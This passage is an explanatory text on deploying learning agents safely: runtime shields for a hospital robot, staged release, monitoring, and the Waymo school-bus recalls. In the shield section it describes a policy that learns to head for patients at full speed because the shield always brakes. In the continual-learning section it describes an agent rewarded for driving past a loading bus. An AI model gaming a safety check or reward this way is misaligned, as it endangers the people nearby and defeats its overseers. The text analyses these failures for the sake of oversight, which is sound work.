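Porter and colleagues would not accept a plan under which any group bears only risk, or bears risk for a very small benefit without compensation. The delivery plan fails that test for both the sleeping patients and the porter, so the hospital would have to change it, perhaps by banning night deliveries and retraining the porter for another job. If it couldn't fix such problems, it shouldn't deploy the robot. The team must also check that the system doesn't entrench existing inequalities. Porter and colleagues' own example is a robotaxi service whose cars might be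 convenient for most passengers but inaccessible to disabled ones.

This comparison includes benefit and consent, which EthicAR's cost function cannot represent. Its equality term is zero when the car's occupant and a pedestrian face the same collision risk, even though the occupant chose the journey and benefits from it, while the pedestrian may get nothing and never agreed to the risk. Equal risk could therefore still be unjust under PRAISE. The remedy might lie outside the software. For example, the taxi company could pay for safer crossings.

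Consent is the weakest part of the template. Porter and colleagues want people to have the information and the opportunity to agree or opt out, but a pedestrian can't opt out of sharing a street with driverless cars. They suggest that trustworthy regulators could consent on the public's behalf. This may be the only practical answer, though it makes "consent" mean something much closer to democratic approval. Respect for autonomy also includes whether people can physically stop the machine and whether it responds to things they care about. For example, a woman alone in a robotaxi at night might not want it to pick up a group of drunk men.

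PRAISE doesn't establish who is responsible for harm, which Porter and colleagues leave to a separate argument because it raises legal questions beyond the template. They do warn against blaming passengers for events they could hardly control. A hospital would face the same issue if it told nurses to "supervise" the robot while they did their normal work. Before the first delivery, the safety case should name who will investigate an injury, who will pay compensation and who has the authority to take the robot out of service.

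The final step is a discussion in which specialists and representatives of the people affected adjust the plan until everyone can endorse it. Porter and colleagues warn that rich and powerful participants could dominate, so they recommend strong representation for the most vulnerable groups and an independent person, such as an ethicist, to keep the discussion on track. They also acknowledge that many of the harms and benefits have no agreed measure. Because their robotaxi service is hypothetical, the paper shows that the questions fit together but not that the process leads to better decisions. They list real examples as the next step. *The BIG Argument*, from the University of York, has since combined PRAISE with AMLAS and a third method, for autonomous systems in complex environments.

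### Whether an approver would examine the cost function

AMLAS-RL requires the development log to contain the reward function and any cost function, so an approver can ask to see them. For EthicAR, these would show that average risk, inequality and worst-case harm have equal weights, and the approver could ask who chose them. AMLAS-RL doesn't require the developers to justify such weights morally. That justification would belong in an ethics argument, which an approver may have no power to demand.

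The law can set a safety standard for automated driving without regulating the cost function a vehicle uses. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to write safety principles that aim for vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This is stricter than a comparison with the average driver, but it still concerns how safe the vehicles are. In principle, a company could therefore meet the standard with almost any cost function, including a selfish one that happened to produce careful driving.

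Germany's road traffic law, as amended in 2021, also requires that an autonomous vehicle's accident-avoidance system be designed not to weigh lives by personal characteristics when the vehicle can't avoid endangering one life or another. Checking this means examining what the system takes into account. EthicAR's harm formula would probably pass, since it uses mass, speed and the angle of impact but not age or sex.

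Even then, reading the cost function isn't enough. Porter and colleagues point out that a robotaxi could be biased against some pedestrians because its training data didn't represent the local population. If its cameras detect children later than adults, children will be at greater risk even though the cost function gives everyone equal weight. An approver would discover this delay only by testing the car with child-sized dummies as well as adult ones.

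## Limiting and monitoring the agent after release

A safety case relies on evidence gathered before the robot's first delivery. Once the robot is working among patients, the hospital can still block dangerous actions as they arise, restrict where and when the robot runs, and monitor for harm that nobody predicted.

### Checking each action before it happens

Runtime enforcement puts a separate program, often called a *shield*, between the policy and the motors. When the policy proposes an action, the shield checks it against a rule and lets only permitted actions reach the motors. The rule applies to every step of every trip, unlike a limit on expected cost, which applies to an average over trips.

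Suppose the rule is that the corridor robot must always be able to stop before it reaches the nearest person. If the robot's speed is v, and its brakes respond after a delay t and then slow it at a rate a, it needs a distance of

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

With a delay of 0.2 seconds and braking at 2 metres per second squared, the robot needs 0.45 metres to stop from 1 metre per second and 0.86 metres to stop from 1.5 metres per second. If a patient is standing 0.7 metres ahead, the shield permits 1 metre per second but blocks 1.5.

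The rule also needs an assumption about what the patient will do. A robot moving at 1 metre per second takes 0.7 seconds to stop and travels 0.45 metres in that time. A patient walking towards it at the same speed covers another 0.7 metres, so the robot needs 1.15 metres in total. A shield designed for people who stand still would let the robot hit her, but one designed for people who might start running at any moment would keep the robot stationary for most of the day.

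The shield must then replace the action it has blocked. A full stop is the simplest replacement and the easiest to test, but it can startle people and block the corridor. The shield could instead choose the nearest permitted action, which is a speed of about 1.3 metres per second in this example, or the permitted action that the policy ranks highest. The nearest permitted action changes the robot's behaviour least but leaves no margin for error. Sometimes the rule forbids every available action, for instance when a patient steps out in front of the moving robot. The designer then needs a ranking of bad outcomes, as in MoralityGym's dilemmas.

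A shield added only after training will push the robot into situations the policy never practised. If the shield runs during training, though, the policy may learn to head for patients at full speed, because the shield always brakes in time and the policy receives no penalty. A small penalty for each blocked action removes that incentive. The hospital can also track the number of blocked actions after release, since a rise can be a sign that something has changed before anyone gets hurt.

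The shield calculates distances from the robot's estimate of where people are, so it can't protect someone the sensors miss. If the camera misses a patient behind a laundry trolley, the shield will treat the corridor as empty and permit full speed. If the camera misses one patient in 200, the shield protects at most 9,950 out of 10,000, and a stricter rule only makes the robot slower around those 9,950. Adding a second sensor that misses one patient in 100 would cut the combined miss rate to one in 20,000 if the two failed independently. But a trolley that hides a patient from the camera may well hide her from a laser scanner too.

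A rule can partly allow for this by requiring the agent to treat every hidden space as occupied. This is the duty of caution discussed after the Santa Monica collision. It would protect the patient behind the trolley, but not a visible patient whom the camera system misclassifies as a curtain.

### Enforcing nine rules on a care robot

De Sanctis and colleagues, who wrote the nine SLEEC rules for a robot that helps patients with diabetes, also built a program to enforce them. Besides blocking actions, the program sends the robot a task that overrides its plan when a rule applies. One part turns sensor readings into true-or-false conditions, such as "the room is too warm" at 26°C or above. A second part runs the rules, and a third translates the result into tasks.

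Under one rule, the robot closes the door when a patient who values privacy is about to exercise. If the room is too warm, it asks permission to leave the door open instead. Under another rule, when a patient asks for food between meals, the robot explains why she can't eat yet. If her glucose is low, it instead brings an approved snack and informs a nurse.

De Sanctis and colleagues tested the program on 750 cases with randomly generated conditions and worked out the correct response to each. The program got them all right. The robot received its task an average of 76.1 milliseconds after conditions changed, and the longest delay was 104 milliseconds. Such delays hardly matter when the task is to show the next exercise. But a robot moving at 1.5 metres per second covers 11 centimetres in 76 milliseconds, so a shield that controlled the brakes would have to include the distance travelled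 during the delay in the robot's stopping distance.

Evaluating the rules took 1.68 milliseconds of the total. In 5,500 further cases with artificial rulebooks, the evaluation time grew with roughly the square of the number of clauses, but was still less than 300 milliseconds with around 300 clauses. The care robot's nine rules have only 23 clauses in total.

The perfect score shows only that the program applies the rules correctly to the facts it receives. A test program supplied the conditions directly, in place of the robot's camera and the patient's smartwatch, and a small wheeled robot stood in for the humanoid. If a patient's glucose is low but her smartwatch reports a normal level, the robot will follow the rule, refuse her food and explain why.

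The correct answers also came from the same reading of the rules as the program. In the logic that De Sanctis and colleagues print, the response Oᵢ applies when

$$C_0 \wedge C_1 \wedge \cdots \wedge C_i \wedge \neg C_{i+1}$$

where C₀ is the condition that triggers the rule, C₁ is the first exception and so on. An exception therefore counts only if every exception before it also holds. In the exercise rule, the exceptions are too few repetitions, encouragement already given and a physical problem, in that order. Suppose a patient completes all ten repetitions and hurts her knee on the last. The first exception doesn't hold, so the robot shows her the next exercise after a minute and never alerts the nurse. The test would have marked this response as correct.

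The robot's main program might catch a severe injury, but the gap shows why someone who didn't write the rules should test them on realistic cases. The four experts who reviewed the rules were academics in fields related to computer science, and all had published on SLEEC methods.

The team also tried the exercise rule on the real humanoid, which responded correctly, although the prototype couldn't yet handle time limits such as "after one minute". None of the tests used a learned policy. The design allows for one, but how well it would work with a reinforcement learning agent is still unknown.

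### Releasing the robot in stages

A hospital can limit the damage from a mistake by giving the robot more freedom only as evidence accumulates. It can begin with silent running, in which a porter pushes a trolley that carries the robot's sensors and computer. The software records what it would have done, and the team compares this with what the porter did. This puts nobody at risk, and the team learns which people the cameras miss in the real corridor. But if the porter waits for a patient and the software would have squeezed past, the recording can't show how the patient would have reacted.

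The conditions for moving on, and for going back, should be numbers that the hospital writes down before each stage begins. Here is one possible set:

| Stage | Condition for advancing | Condition for withdrawing |
|---|---|---|
| Silent running beside a porter | The software detects 3,000 people in a row | It misses anyone in its path, which restarts the count after a fix |
| Supervised use, with an attendant who can stop the robot | 1,000 trips without a touch and with at most 10 interventions | Any injury, or two touches in a block of 100 trips |
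| One corridor from 10 a.m. to 4 p.m., without an attendant | 3,000 trips without an injury, and a stuck robot on fewer than 1% of them | As above, or any delay to an emergency team |
| Expansion by one ward or one shift at a time | The same results again in each new place | As above, with a return to the last approved places and hours |

Under the rule of three, 3,000 trips without an injury show with 95% confidence that the injury rate is below one in 1,000. At 40 trips a day, they take 75 days.

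The threshold of two touches is a compromise between false alarms and slow detection. If the robot touches someone on one trip in 1,000, about 0.5% of blocks will contain two or more touches, which means a false alarm roughly every 18 months. If the rate rises to one in 50, each block has a 60% chance of triggering a withdrawal. A single injury is serious enough to act on immediately.

California requires a similar sequence for driverless cars under rules adopted in April 2026 (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). A company must test with a driver on board, then without one, before it can carry the public (Covington, *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment*, 2026). Most vehicles need 50,000 test miles at each testing stage, and heavy trucks need 500,000 (Sidley, *California Finalizes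 a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026).

These distances ensure some experience but are too short to show much about harm. At the human benchmark of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, ordinary drivers would have about 0.2 such crashes in 50,000 miles. A car that completed the distance without an injury crash could still have them 16 times as often as ordinary drivers do. The condition for withdrawing a permit is vaguer. The department can revoke one if a vehicle poses an "unreasonable risk", but Covington points out that the rules don't define the term.

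Waymo's freeway service shows how hard it is to judge when a withdrawn system is ready to return. In April 2026, Waymo's cars drove past closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix six times, and the company restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' response to closures. On 18 May, seven cars entered lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day, began installing new software on 16 June and started to resume freeway trips on 25 June, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

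The problem recurred when three cars entered an active closure on Route 101, and on 11 November the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state until the company shows it has taken effective corrective action, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo suspended freeway service nationwide but continued testing with specialists at the wheel, so its freeway driving is back at the supervised stage. It issued another recall that month and was still working on the remedy, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

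Waymo quickly withdrew the service. However, its published condition for returning in May was that engineers had found and addressed the root causes, with no measured result required. A stronger condition would be, for example, 300 supervised drives past construction zones without an incursion, which would put the failure rate below 1%.

Limits on the places and conditions in which an agent may operate also depend on knowing when they apply. NHTSA records that Waymo responded to the problem of flooded roads by tightening its weather restrictions and updating its maps by 20 April 2026, while it worked on a permanent remedy. In May, according to CBS News, the company paused its service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets.

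### The school buses in Austin and Atlanta

Texas drivers must stop for a school bus showing its stop signals and stay stopped. In September 2025, some of Waymo's cars began driving on after stopping for these buses, while the signals were still active.

Waymo traced the fault to a software release dated 20 August, according to the recall report it later filed, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The release changed a different part of the software, which predicted what other road users intended to do. As a result, a car waiting for a school bus could calculate that it was in the bus's way and move off, so the feature overrode a rule meant to keep children safe.

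The report doesn't mention reinforcement learning, and no public evidence shows that an ethics-aware form of it was involved. The case is still relevant because an agent with several objectives can fail in the same way.

Waymo's own monitoring picked up the first known event on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then carried on. On the same day in Atlanta, a Waymo car stopped beside a school bus and then drove around its front, close to children getting off. NHTSA learned of the Atlanta event from the media and opened an investigation on 17 October (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). Because the fleet was covering about two million miles a week, the agency thought there had very likely been others. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2025) later obtained video of six incidents in the city. In at least three, a Waymo car crossed a double yellow line to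 get around a bus.

Waymo's engineers found the fault in October while investigating a rise in such events. The company installed a fix in stages between 5 and 17 November.

On 20 November, the Austin school district sent Waymo a letter, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), listing 19 violations since the start of the school year. Five happened after Waymo assured the district on 5 November that it had updated the software. In one of these, a car passed a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo stop driving for about eight hours on school days, around the morning and afternoon bus runs. On 24 November, Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, asked Waymo whether it had stopped driving during those hours and whether it would file a recall.

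The five later violations are weak evidence against the fix, because some of the cars may not have received it yet. An incident on 1 December is stronger evidence, because every car had been running the new software for two weeks. The district's police chief told Fox Business that a Waymo car had passed a bus whose red lights had been flashing for nearly a minute, and that Waymo had refused to suspend operations (*US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars*).

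Waymo filed the recall on 10 December. It covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the fix. In Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), Mauricio Peña, the company's chief safety officer, said that its cars had 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, but that high standards mean "recognizing when our behavior should be better". However, crash counts don't include illegal passes, the subject of the district's complaint.

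### A wrong answer from a remote worker

On 12 January 2026, at about 7:55 a.m., a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up students. Its red lights were flashing and both stop arms were out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Three cars then drove past the bus.

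The Waymo car sent the question "Is this a school bus with active signals?" to the company's remote assistance staff. After a fourth car passed, a worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. The car behind it followed. Nobody was hurt. The NTSB is still investigating and has not determined the probable cause.

Until its human fallback answered, the automated car had done better than the human drivers around it by stopping and requesting help when it was unsure. That answer made the outcome worse, so a team can't assume that adding a person always adds safety and has to measure how often that person is wrong.

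Suppose cars send workers questions about 1,000 buses with active signals, and the workers wrongly answer "no" for 2% of them. Twenty cars will drive past a loading bus. If the company required a "no" from two workers, and their mistakes were independent, the expected number would fall to 0.4. But both workers would probably see the same video, so sun glare that hid the lights from one could hide them from the other.

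Treating the two answers differently would help more, because a wrong "yes" usually just makes the car wait briefly, while a wrong "no" can put a child in danger. The company could accept a "yes" immediately but have the car wait after a "no" until the bus moves off or a second camera angle confirms that its signals are off. A bus that has broken down would need another procedure. The rule would also add to delays like those that built up during San Francisco's power cut, though on such a day cars meet far fewer buses that need checking than dark traffic lights.

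California's new rules require remote assistants to hold a driving licence, as Sidley notes. A licence is evidence that someone knows the law on school buses, but it is little evidence that they can spot a flashing light on a video feed from another state. Sending assistants recorded scenes with known answers during their shifts and counting their mistakes would test this better.

Nearly six weeks before the January event, NHTSA asked Waymo to describe the role of remote assistance around stopped school buses and the criteria for letting a car proceed (*Information Request ID PE25013-1*, 2025).

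### Finding out whether the fix worked

The November fix stopped the cars from putting courtesy to the bus ahead of waiting for it. In January, the car moved because a person had told it that the signals were off, so the fix could have worked as intended without preventing this violation. Tests of a fix should include the remote staff and measure the outcome that matters, in this case how often a car passes a loading bus for any reason.

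By mid-January, the Austin district had counted 24 violations, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. That is five more than in the letter of 20 November, over roughly six school weeks. At the district's earlier rate of about 1.5 a week, there would have been nine more. The lower count is encouraging, but there would be about a 12% chance of seeing five or fewer even if nothing had improved.

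On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the incidents that followed it. A majority of the incidents in NHTSA's first investigation happened after 17 November 2025, by which time Waymo had finished installing the fix, so the remedy didn't end the problem. NHTSA's summary doesn't give the numbers. The faulty software had been in wide use for only about nine weeks before that date, so even a much lower rate of violations could add up to a majority over the following months.

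Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" and had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times, which puts the number of vehicles under investigation at 2,895. The lack of citations is meaningful evidence, since Waymo had linked 12 to the original fault over seven weeks in autumn 2025. At that rate, it would have received more than 30 in the roughly 20 school weeks between March and the query. But the lack of citations is better evidence for the changes Waymo made after the recall than for the fix in the recall itself. Citations also depend on someone recording the violation and deciding to issue one, and the first event on Waymo's list didn't lead to a citation.

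The most useful missing figure is the number of stopped school buses the cars encountered, which NHTSA requested in December 2025 for every vehicle. With it, anyone could compare violations per encounter before and after the fix, regardless of fleet size or the length of school holidays.

### Counting the events that nobody reported

Outsiders found much of what is publicly known about the case. A news report prompted the federal investigation, and school buses in Austin carry cameras that record passing cars. Waymo's own monitoring also caught the first event and a rise in October. But a company's monitoring software may miss the same things its cars miss. If a car doesn't recognise the bus's signals, its log may show an ordinary overtaking manoeuvre.

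Two independent sources can also help to estimate how many events both of them missed. If the company finds n₁ violations, the bus cameras find n₂ and m appear on both lists, the estimated total is

$$N \approx \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

Biologists use the same method to count fish in a lake. Suppose the company has 12 violations on its list and the district has 15, with 9 on both. The estimated total is 20. The two lists together contain 18 different violations, so about two are probably on neither. The estimate is too low if both sources tend to miss the same events, such as those on dark mornings.

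NHTSA asked Waymo how it first learned of each incident, and the answers would provide most of the information needed for this calculation. A hospital could do the same by comparing the robot's log with a simple form on which patients and nurses report that the robot touched or frightened someone. If few of the patients' reports match anything in the log, the hospital cannot safely rely on the log to decide when to withdraw the robot.

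### Whether a released agent should keep learning

An update caused the school-bus fault, and later updates had to correct it. Even if a hospital therefore decides never to change a robot that works, the patients, the staff and the floor will still change.

Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual*, argue against freezing a policy at release. They argue that the real world is too complex for an agent to learn fully in any finite period of training, and that it keeps changing after release. The agent's own actions change how people behave, conditions drift, the designers' goals shift, and unforeseen situations arise. If the agent still receives a reward signal showing how well it is doing, freezing the policy wastes that information. They limit the argument to cases where such a signal exists, and accept that a program for a solved game such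 as checkers has nothing left to learn.

Cursor Tab, a program that suggests code to programmers, handles more than 400 million requests a day and repeats its cycle of release and data collection every 1.5 to 2 hours. This continued learning led it to make 21% fewer suggestions and raised the rate at which programmers accepted them by 28%. The taxi company Lyft used a learning system to match drivers with passengers, which added more than $30 million a year to its revenue.

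In both cases the feedback is quick and a mistake does little harm, because a programmer can ignore a bad suggestion. Passing a school bus gives misleading feedback. On 12 January nobody crashed, and the car got moving sooner than if it had waited. An agent learning from progress and collisions would have earned a slightly higher reward for driving on, and would have become more likely to do it again. Continual learning can therefore make an unmodelled harm worse after release.

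Constant updates also make the evidence outdated. If the corridor robot got a new policy every two hours and made its 40 daily trips around the clock, each version would complete about three trips. Three trips without an injury rule out only injury rates above 63%. Lyft faced a version of this problem even though its mistakes did little harm. Its engineers wrote that "trusting an algorithm that can update itself is difficult", and tested the system extensively before introducing it worldwide.

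Behdin and colleagues are right that a frozen policy can become unsafe without changing, for instance when pedestrians learn that a car always gives way. A frozen policy therefore needs an expiry date and a trigger for earlier retesting, such as a rise in the number of actions the shield blocks.

On present evidence, frozen and retested versions are better for decisions that can injure someone. The hospital can collect data every day and train a candidate away from the patients. The candidate can then run silently beside the current version, pass a test such as Dejavu and repeat the stages of release before it takes over. Learning after release suits decisions where a mistake causes a delay of only a few minutes, such as which parcel to carry first, as long as the shield stays fixed. Even then, someone should check the waiting times for each ward, because an agent rewarded for the number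 of deliveries could gradually learn to leave the most distant patients until last.
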